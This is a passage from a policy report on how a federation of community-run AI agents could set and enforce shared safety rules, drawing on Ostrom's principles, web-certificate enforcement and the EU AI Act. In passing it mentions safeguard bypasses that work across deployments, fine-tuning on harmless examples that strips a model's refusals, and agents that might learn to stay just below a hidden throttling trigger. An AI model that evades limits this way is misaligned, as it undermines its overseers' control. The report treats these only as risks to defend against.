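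This is a problem for a federation that tests each member's model separately, because all 200 models could pass. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) addresses the related question of how to test safeguards against people who hide what they are doing. A system that reviews all of a user's requests together is more likely to detect a harmful purpose than one that judges each request alone. In a federation, though, those requests may be spread across several members' records.

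A universal assistant has this weakness too, since an abuser can combine it with an open-weight model on a laptop. The assistant's provider would see only the requests sent to it. Federation makes combining models easier because they are already connected.

### A weakness that works everywhere

Anyone who finds a way around the universal assistant's safeguards can use that method wherever the assistant is available. In a federation with several base models, the same method may work on only some of them.

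Suppose a trick works on a universal assistant that 200 organisations use, and the provider fixes the flaw in two days. The organisations are exposed for 400 days in total. Now suppose the 200 belong to a federation, 40 of them run the affected model, and each week half of those still exposed fix it. These 40 are exposed for about ten days each on average, so the total is again about 400 days.

The two arrangements then do about equally well against harm that grows with the number of exposed organisations, such as theft of their users' data. But someone who needs only one model that will comply is stopped after two days by the universal provider's repair, while the federation takes more than five weeks to get down to one exposed member. A universal provider would lose this advantage if it were slow to notice the trick.

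### What attackers used in 2026

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using automated tools that security professionals had developed to test clients' defences. They combined these with cheap, capable open models or with illegally resold access to hosted models. The tool that the NCSC saw most often was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

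The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, so they could find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

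Attackers therefore already get around both kinds of control. An open model has no provider to ban them, and a reseller lets them back into a service that would. The article doesn't report how many attackers used each route. This matters for policy because stricter checks on who buys access to a hosted model would hinder a reseller's customers but would not affect those using open models.

### How much a federation adds

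Most of these attackers don't need a federation, because public models are already good enough for much of what they do. A careless member adds more in some respects than in others:

| What an abuser wants | How to get it without a federation | What a careless member adds |
|---|---|---|
| A model that rarely refuses | Download a public one | Almost nothing |
| A model more capable than any public one | Buy resold access to a hosted model | Another account that somebody can resell |
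| A sender that other organisations trust | Steal or imitate one | A valid credential that 199 other members accept |

A trusted sender's identity is probably the most valuable thing an abuser can gain from the network. If a stranger's agent asks a hospital for a patient's address, the hospital's software can refuse because the agent is unknown. If the same request comes from an account at a member housing association, it carries a valid credential and looks routine. Email attackers resend signed messages for the same reason, to exploit the signer's reputation. Portal Kombat could have installed free software on its own servers, but administrators could have blocked those one by one. Its accounts are instead mixed in with honest ones on other people's servers.

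A stolen staff login would cause similar trouble on a universal assistant, but the provider could compare the login's requests with everything else the hospital and the housing association normally do. Each member of a federation would see only its own side of the activity.

When members rent their models, the host can notice some abuse that they miss. If a school with 40 teachers sends 100,000 requests in one night, somebody has probably stolen its access or is reselling it, and the host can suspend the account before morning. But if the school runs an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody outside the school sees those requests.

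## Which common rules would a federation need, and who could enforce them?

Since the other members can't watch a school that runs its own model, they depend on what the school has promised and on what they can do if it breaks the promise. In the invented federation, seven rules would cover most of the failures that spread from one member to another:

| Rule | What a member agrees to do | Failure the rule should limit |
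|---|---|---|
| Identity and owner | Register each agent under a named organisation, and keep the entry after deleting the agent | A complaint about "dispatch agent 7", which nobody can trace |
| Minimum tests | Run the shared tests in its users' languages after every change of model, tuning or instructions | Harmless tuning that weakens refusals |
| Logging | Keep records of exchanges on a separate system, in a format that others can link to theirs | An accident that no single member's records explain |
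| Incident notice | Warn affected members within a fixed time, with example inputs | Halved doses that only one member knows about |
| Update deadlines | Install a correction, or switch off the affected function, by a set date | The ten members that never update |
| Graduated penalties | Accept a warning first, then restrictions, then suspension | A penalty so severe that nobody dares to use it |
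| Expulsion and appeal | Leave if the others decide so, after a hearing before people who don't compete with it | A member that shelters fraudsters, or an honest one shut out by mistake |

The list leaves most other decisions to communities, such as what their assistants tell people about religion. Reid and colleagues recommend many of the same rules. They add that the agreement should specify whose reading of a disputed exchange is final, because otherwise each side can claim that its own agent acted correctly. They also recommend that if the shared infrastructure slows or pauses agents that take too much of a resource, the exact trigger should stay secret so that agents don't learn to stay just below it.

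Rules should require actions rather than documents, because a requirement for a document is easy to satisfy. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) counted 458,467 popular domains with a DMARC policy on forged email. Only 46.9% of these policies request that receivers quarantine or reject all such messages. The most common policy, copied character for character by 58,064 domains, requests no action. Google and Yahoo's rules for bulk senders had required a policy, and many owners did no more than publish one. A federation that required every member to "have an incident plan" might similarly receive the same plan from many members. A rule to "switch off the affected function within 24 hours of a warning" is harder to satisfy on paper.

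### Ostrom's principles and the problem of copies

In 1990 Elinor Ostrom published eight design principles. The shared resources that lasted tended to have:

1. clear boundaries around the resource and the people entitled to use it
2. rules that suit local conditions and share costs in proportion to benefits
3. a say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect
4. monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users
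5. penalties that start small and grow with repeated or serious offences
6. quick, cheap ways to settle disputes
7. outside authorities that let users organise themselves
8. several layers of organisation, if the resource is part of a larger system.

The federation's register of agents defines its boundary, and its tests, logs and incident notices provide monitoring. Ostrom's second principle suggests that update deadlines shouldn't be the same for everyone. A hospital with staff on duty all night can switch off a translation agent within an hour, while a housing association with one part-time technician may need until Monday. The deadline could depend on how much harm the agent can do, so the housing association would have until Monday only if its agent handles nothing urgent. The federation also needs a procedure for changing the seven rules, in which all 200 members have a vote.

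The comparison with irrigators fails when a member is expelled. Irrigators can cut off an expelled farmer's water by closing the gate to the field. An expelled federation member that holds a model's weights keeps the model and can copy it for anyone. Unlike water, a model also isn't used up, so the remaining members lose no part of their own copies.

Members can, however, use up other organisations' trust in the federation's credentials. Suppose a hospital receives three fraudulent requests for patients' addresses, all with valid credentials from one careless member. Its staff might then phone to confirm every request, which would delay honest members too. Expelling the careless member protects this trust, because its credentials are useless once others refuse them. Expulsion can therefore enforce rules about how members deal with each other, but it does much less to protect the expelled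 member's own users or the public.

### How a browser decides which websites to trust

Web certificates also depend on acceptance by others, and people have about three decades of experience enforcing rules about them. When someone opens a hospital's website, the browser needs the site's *public key*, a number that lets it check that it has reached the right site. An impostor could send a different key, so the site presents a *certificate*, a statement, signed by an organisation called a *certificate authority*, that a particular key belongs to a particular web address.

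Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities, called a *root store*. An authority on the list usually signs a certificate for an intermediate organisation, which signs the website's certificate, and the browser checks every signature in this chain. According to *Certificate Root Stores* (2021), Mozilla, Apple, Microsoft and Google each maintain such a list and decide by their own standards which authorities to include and when to remove them.

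In the basic system, any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any website. Even if a bank chooses its own authority carefully, an attacker can impersonate it with a certificate from a careless authority in another country.

### The breach at DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder exploited this weakness through DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that also issued certificates for government services. Fox-IT's investigation report for the Dutch government, *Black Tulip* (2012), dates the first break-in to 17 June. The intruder reached the part of the network that held the signing servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and hired a security firm. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem.

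On 28 August, 40 days after the detection, somebody publicly posted a false certificate that DigiNotar had missed, which covered all addresses ending in google.com. For weeks, attackers had used it to place themselves between Google and its users, whose browsers had accepted the signature without a warning. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran, and treats the count as a very rough estimate of the number of people affected.

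Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others. The intruder had controlled all eight signing servers, and DigiNotar kept most of its logs on those servers, where Fox-IT found signs of tampering. A missing log entry therefore didn't prove that a certificate had never been issued. This is the reason to keep a federation's logs on a separate system.

Nobody could tell all the false certificates from the genuine ones, so the safe course was to reject everything that the affected parts of DigiNotar had signed. Virus Bulletin's *Iranians spied on using rogue DigiNotar certificates* (2011) reports that all major browsers had removed DigiNotar by 2 September. The next day, a director acting for the Dutch state took up a post at the company. The state could manage what remained of DigiNotar, but the browser makers had already decided that their browsers would no longer accept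 its certificates.

### Public logs and expiry dates

An authority can publish a list of certificates it has revoked, but *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) found that software mostly didn't use these lists. Distributing them takes effort, and checking each certificate with the authority reveals which sites the user visits. Browser makers ship their own lists of blocked certificates instead.

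Engineers also built a system of public logs called *Certificate Transparency*. The authority sends each new certificate to a log that anyone can read and nobody can edit without being detected. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, and browsers can refuse a certificate that lacks one. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) notes that Apple's Safari requires at least two timestamps for certificates valid for less than 15 months. A company can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. If this system had existed in 2011, the intruder would have had to either publish the google.com certificate, where Google could see it, or use one that browsers refused.

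A federation could keep a similar log of agents, their model versions and their test results. If the broadcaster registered a cheaper base model on Sunday without a new test for dosage errors, the hospital's software could detect this and stop sending the broadcaster medicine instructions. But a certificate has to be shown to a browser to be of any use, while a member can run a model it never registered, so the federation would also need remote attestation of the model each member is running.

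Certificates also expire. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) found that about 62% of the certificates for websites in the EU were valid for around 90 days in February 2025. A federation could let test results expire in the same way. A member that stopped testing would then lose its approval after 90 days, without anyone having to accuse it of anything. The broadcaster would need at least four rounds of tests a year, at about $1,600 each for the safety prompts alone.

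### How Chrome stopped trusting Entrust

In June 2024, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large certificate authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, unkept promises to improve and no measurable progress in response to publicly disclosed incidents. Google argued that these failures together outweighed the benefit of keeping Entrust on its list of trusted authorities, even though nobody had broken into Entrust's signing servers.

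The penalty took effect on 12 November, about 20 weeks after the announcement. From then on, people who opened a site with a newer Entrust certificate saw a full-page warning. Older certificates kept working until they expired, so websites had time to switch to another authority. The public logs made this distinction possible because they provide their own timestamps, whereas an authority could backdate the issue date it writes in a certificate.

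Google has since used similar penalties against other authorities. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would remove Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock after a year of worrying behaviour. In July 2026 Chrome was due to remove three of DigiCert's root certificates because DigiCert had also used them for purposes other than websites.

| Authority | Reason | Penalty | Certificates already issued |
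|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | An intruder issued false certificates | Browsers removed it within days of the public exposure | Browsers rejected them |
| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated compliance failures | Chrome refused new certificates after 20 weeks' notice | They worked until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Repeated compliance failures | Chrome refused new certificates after nine weeks' notice | They worked until they expired |
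| DigiCert, 2026 | Three roots served mixed purposes | Chrome removed only those roots | They work until they expire |

Penalties like these could let a federation punish a member without harming its users more than necessary. Suppose the city misses the deadline for correcting its translation model. The federation could first bar the city's agent from new medical exchanges, but let it finish current tasks that don't involve translation and keep booking vehicles. Suspending the whole agent would leave patients without transport because of a translation fault. But a member that is leaking patients' addresses should be cut off immediately, as DigiNotar was, and have its appeal heard afterwards.

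Google also lets an organisation set its own copies of Chrome to keep trusting Entrust. A hospital in the federation could similarly accept an expelled translator for its own messages, at its own risk, but it shouldn't be able to pass those messages on as if they came from an approved agent.

### Why the decision of a few browsers was enough

Certificate authorities and browser makers both belong to the CA/Browser Forum, which writes minimum requirements for certificates. The forum can't make browsers reject certificates, so browser makers enforce the rules through their root stores, the lists of authorities their browsers trust. The largest browser maker has a lot of leverage. In August 2026, Chrome accounted for 68.7% of human web traffic and Safari for 17.6%, according to TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). A shop whose certificate fails in Chrome could lose about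 two-thirds of its visitors, so hardly anyone would buy one. DigiCert, which sells competing certificates, lists cut-off dates for new Entrust certificates at Apple and Mozilla that fall within three weeks of Google's.

This arrangement makes enforcement fast and has probably made the web much safer. It also gives a few companies power over organisations that never agreed to it. Google's 2025 decision, for example, affected the Executive Yuan, the executive branch of Taiwan's government. In its announcements, Google gave its reasons and the dates but named no outside body that could overturn the decision.

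Google also has a conflict of interest because it issues certificates through Google Trust Services and can remove its competitors from the list that matters most. In the sample that Azevedo and colleagues studied, Google Trust Services had issued about 19% of the certificates for EU websites, second only to the free service Let's Encrypt. Nothing in the published reasons suggests that Google removed Entrust to gain customers, but an AI company that both sold agents and decided whose agents to trust would face the same suspicion.

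Countries can also lose access for political reasons. In the February 2025 data, American certificate authorities had issued 75.9% of the certificates for EU websites. After Russia invaded Ukraine and sanctions followed, certificate authorities revoked many Russian sites' certificates. Russia's government set up its own certificate authority, but Chrome and Firefox don't recognise it, so Russians need a different browser to use sites that depend on it. A federation with members in several countries would have to decide in advance whether to expel a member for its government's actions.

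### Why open standards don't prevent concentration

The protocols for certificates are open, and anyone can write a browser. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, December 2023) explains why this isn't enough to spread power. It presents one engineer's views, although it appeared in the series that publishes internet standards. It defines centralisation as a state in which one organisation or a small group can exclusively observe, control or profit from an internet function. Open standards are necessary to avoid this, but the people who write them can't control other causes of concentration, such as economies of scale.

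In email, for example, the burden of fighting spam pushes small operators towards large providers. Berezin measured the result among the million most popular domains. In 2016, 44.6% of those that received email ran their own server. By July 2026 the share was 22.4%, and Google and Microsoft together received email for 38.6%. The 2016 figure comes from a somewhat different list of popular domains, so the size of the fall is approximate.

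An operator can also stop connecting to others. Nottingham gives the example of XMPP, an open protocol for chat. Many of the largest services that used it didn't let their users message people on other services, which they could do because the standard was voluntary. A large AI provider could likewise support A2A and MCP, the protocols for connecting agents, and still refuse requests from agents that compete with its own.

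Nottingham doesn't regard all centralisation as harmful. Some functions, such as ensuring that each web address leads to one place, need a single source of truth. A federation's register of agents needs one too, since two agents shouldn't have the same identity. Efforts to decentralise often just move the central point elsewhere. In a federation, power might move from the company that runs the model to the office that decides which agents are in good standing.

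Two of Nottingham's recommendations would limit that office's power. People should be able to switch to another provider easily, and a third party should see and control only what it needs for its task. The office would then learn that the hospital had checked the broadcaster's credential, but would not see the patient's medicine instructions. If the hospital kept a recent copy of the register, the office wouldn't even learn when the two agents communicated.

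### Who could refuse an AI system

A browser's refusal works because a certificate has no other use. An AI model keeps working when others refuse to deal with it, so each possible enforcer has only partial control:

| Possible enforcer | What it can withdraw | What the excluded member keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | The computers it rents out | The weights, which it can run elsewhere |
| Model repository, such as Hugging Face | The page from which people download a model | Every copy already downloaded |
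| Agent registry | The entry or pass that other agents check | Its model and its own users |
| State | Money through fines, and legal permission to operate | Copies that officials can't find or reach |

Cloud companies have the most control over very large models, which few members could run on their own computers. Their control over smaller models is weakening. Stanger (2026) reports in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that Nvidia and Microsoft announced a laptop chip in May 2026 that can run a model with 120 billion parameters. A model repository can delay the spread of a faulty version and warn people who visit the model's page.

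A registry comes closest to a browser's root store, but adding or removing an agent has an effect only if widely used software checks the registry by default. If each of 200 members had to turn on the check, some would forget. The makers of popular agent software might therefore end up with more power than the registry. Members would still govern their own models, but if one company's agents handled two-thirds of all requests to hospitals, it could exclude a translator from most of the market by changing a default setting, as Google can with a certificate authority.

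Reid and colleagues find "no clear institutional home" for the work of connecting different vendors' identity systems. A body with seats for everyone affected could take it on, as the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has done for web addresses. Nottingham warns that such bodies are hard to set up and vulnerable to capture by the interests they govern. In the federation, that risk would probably come mainly from the firms that sell agents to members, since they would have the strongest reason to take part consistently.

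### What European law can enforce

A state can act against a company that has left a federation or never joined one. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model for testing, and it can order corrections, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify.

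Enforcement of the act differs between a universal assistant and a federation. Under the rules on transparency and banned practices, the AI Office supervises an AI system if its provider also provides the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A universal assistant built on its provider's own model would therefore answer mostly to one office, while federation members in ten EU countries might answer to ten authorities with different budgets. The AI Office has opened a channel for companies that build on someone else's model to report its provider, so members that rent or tune a model can complain about a much larger company.

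A community that tunes a model usually doesn't legally become its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, quoted by PYMNTS, it does so only if the tuning causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The main test is whether the tuning used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. A community that becomes a provider this way has a provider's duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

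Almost no community would come close to the line. Suppose the broadcaster's base model learned from 15 trillion *tokens*, the word fragments that models process, and the broadcaster tunes all the model's weights by going through an archive of 100 million tokens three times. The computing power needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens processed, so the tuning takes about 300 million / 15 trillion, or 0.002%, of the original amount. To reach a third of the original amount, the broadcaster would have to process about 5 trillion tokens.

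The computing-power test spares small communities a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. Guo and colleagues destroyed most of a model's refusals by training it on 100 harmless examples. If each example had 500 tokens and the training went through them ten times, that would be 500,000 tokens, or one thirty-millionth of the original training. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission assesses significant change case by case and presumes it when a modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. The Commission could therefore still decide that someone who deliberately removed a powerful model's safeguards had changed its systemic risk, but it might not find out, because nobody has to report tuning on that scale.

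The threshold doesn't exempt a developer that tunes its own model, because any later development by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life cycle, according to Orrick. The provider of a universal assistant would therefore remain responsible for its version in the broadcaster's language. A broadcaster that tuned an open-weight model itself would normally take on none of a model provider's duties, so the federation's rule on minimum tests would have to cover that model. The broadcaster would still have duties as a chatbot operator, such as telling people they are dealing with AI. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

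European law can also require a company to connect its service to others. Nottingham cites the EU's Digital Markets Act as an example of a legal mandate for interoperability, which standards bodies can't impose themselves. The act requires the largest messaging services, which it calls gatekeepers, to exchange messages with smaller services that request it, but lets them take necessary and proportionate steps to protect security. A similar duty for AI agents would stop a dominant provider from shutting out the federation, but regulators would have to judge whether each refusal was a safety measure or an attempt to exclude a competitor. The messaging rules weren't written for agents that book vehicles or read medical instructions, where a connection can do much more harm than an unwanted message.

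### Local rules on a hosted model, or access by tier

Two designs could make the seven rules easier to enforce. In one, a single company hosts the model, and each community writes its own rules for it. In the other, communities run ordinary models themselves, and only people with verified identities can use the most dangerous capabilities.

Stanger proposes a version of the second design. Users of powerful and dangerous capabilities would have to prove who and where they are, much as a driver needs a licence, while less dangerous capabilities would stay open to everyone. Institutions such as public libraries would run small local systems based on Tang and Green's idea of the kami. For example, a county historical society's system might answer questions about old land records. It would have limited computing power and a charter that expired after three years unless the society's board renewed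 it, just as a 90-day certificate expires unless renewed.

The designs differ most in what happens after a fault or an expulsion:

| Event | Local rules on a hosted model | Access by tier |
|---|---|---|
| The model halves some doses | The host corrects it for everyone | Each member corrects its own copy |
| A member shelters fraudsters | The host can end the member's use of the model | The member loses the dangerous tier and keeps its ordinary model |
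| A government demands users' conversations | It can ask the host for all of them | It has to ask each member for its own records |
| The enforcer itself behaves badly | Members can leave if they can take their instructions and data with them | Members lose the dangerous tier but can keep working |

Slow repair is a greater weakness of the tiered design than the fact that an expelled member keeps the ordinary model. A federation could therefore host the few functions where a fault can injure someone and leave the rest to its members. The hospital co-operative, which keeps patient records in its own building, would accept this only if the host couldn't read those records. Stanger points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute as evidence that an operator can prove what software it is running without reading users' data.

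The tiered design also costs far more than most communities could pay. Stanger estimates that a founding federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. That is about $3.3 million a year per institution, or 67 times the $50,000 that each member of the invented federation can afford. Stanger expects philanthropy to pay for the first stage.

Any federation would need someone to decide which capabilities are dangerous and who may use them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the one that the US securities industry funds to regulate itself. It would test models before release, and models would eventually have to pass before they could be used in the United States. Stanger considers this far better than improvised decisions but doubts that an industry can oversee itself. Facebook spent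 more than $200 million on an independent board to review its content decisions, yet in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting the board. Stanger wants civil society to found the governing body because universities depend on AI companies for computing power. Stanger also criticises the US government's review of leading models for using secret tests.

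The history of web certificates supports part of this argument. Google was strict with Entrust, another company, but that doesn't show it would be as strict with its own certificate service. Google could enforce its decision on Entrust because two-thirds of web traffic goes through Chrome. A federation of libraries would be more independent than Google but would have no comparable product, so it would need a law or contract requiring the hosts of the most capable models to follow its decisions.
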